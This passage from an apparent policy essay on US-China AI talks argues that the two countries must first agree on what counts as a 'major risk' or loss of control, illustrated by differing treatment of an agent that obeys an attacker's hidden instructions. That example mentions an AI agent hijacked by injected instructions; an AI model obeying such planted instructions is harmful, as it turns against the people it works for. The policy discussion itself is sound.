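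Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also argues that China and the United States must agree what counts as a "major risk" and as serious loss of control before they can coordinate anything else. Even a perfect translation would not settle disagreements over these definitions, because they are disagreements about policy. For instance, American agencies exclude an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions from their definition of an "SI control incident". If American officials applied that definition to the channel and Chinese officials did not, Chinese officials might expect a call about such an agent when American officials saw no reason to make one.
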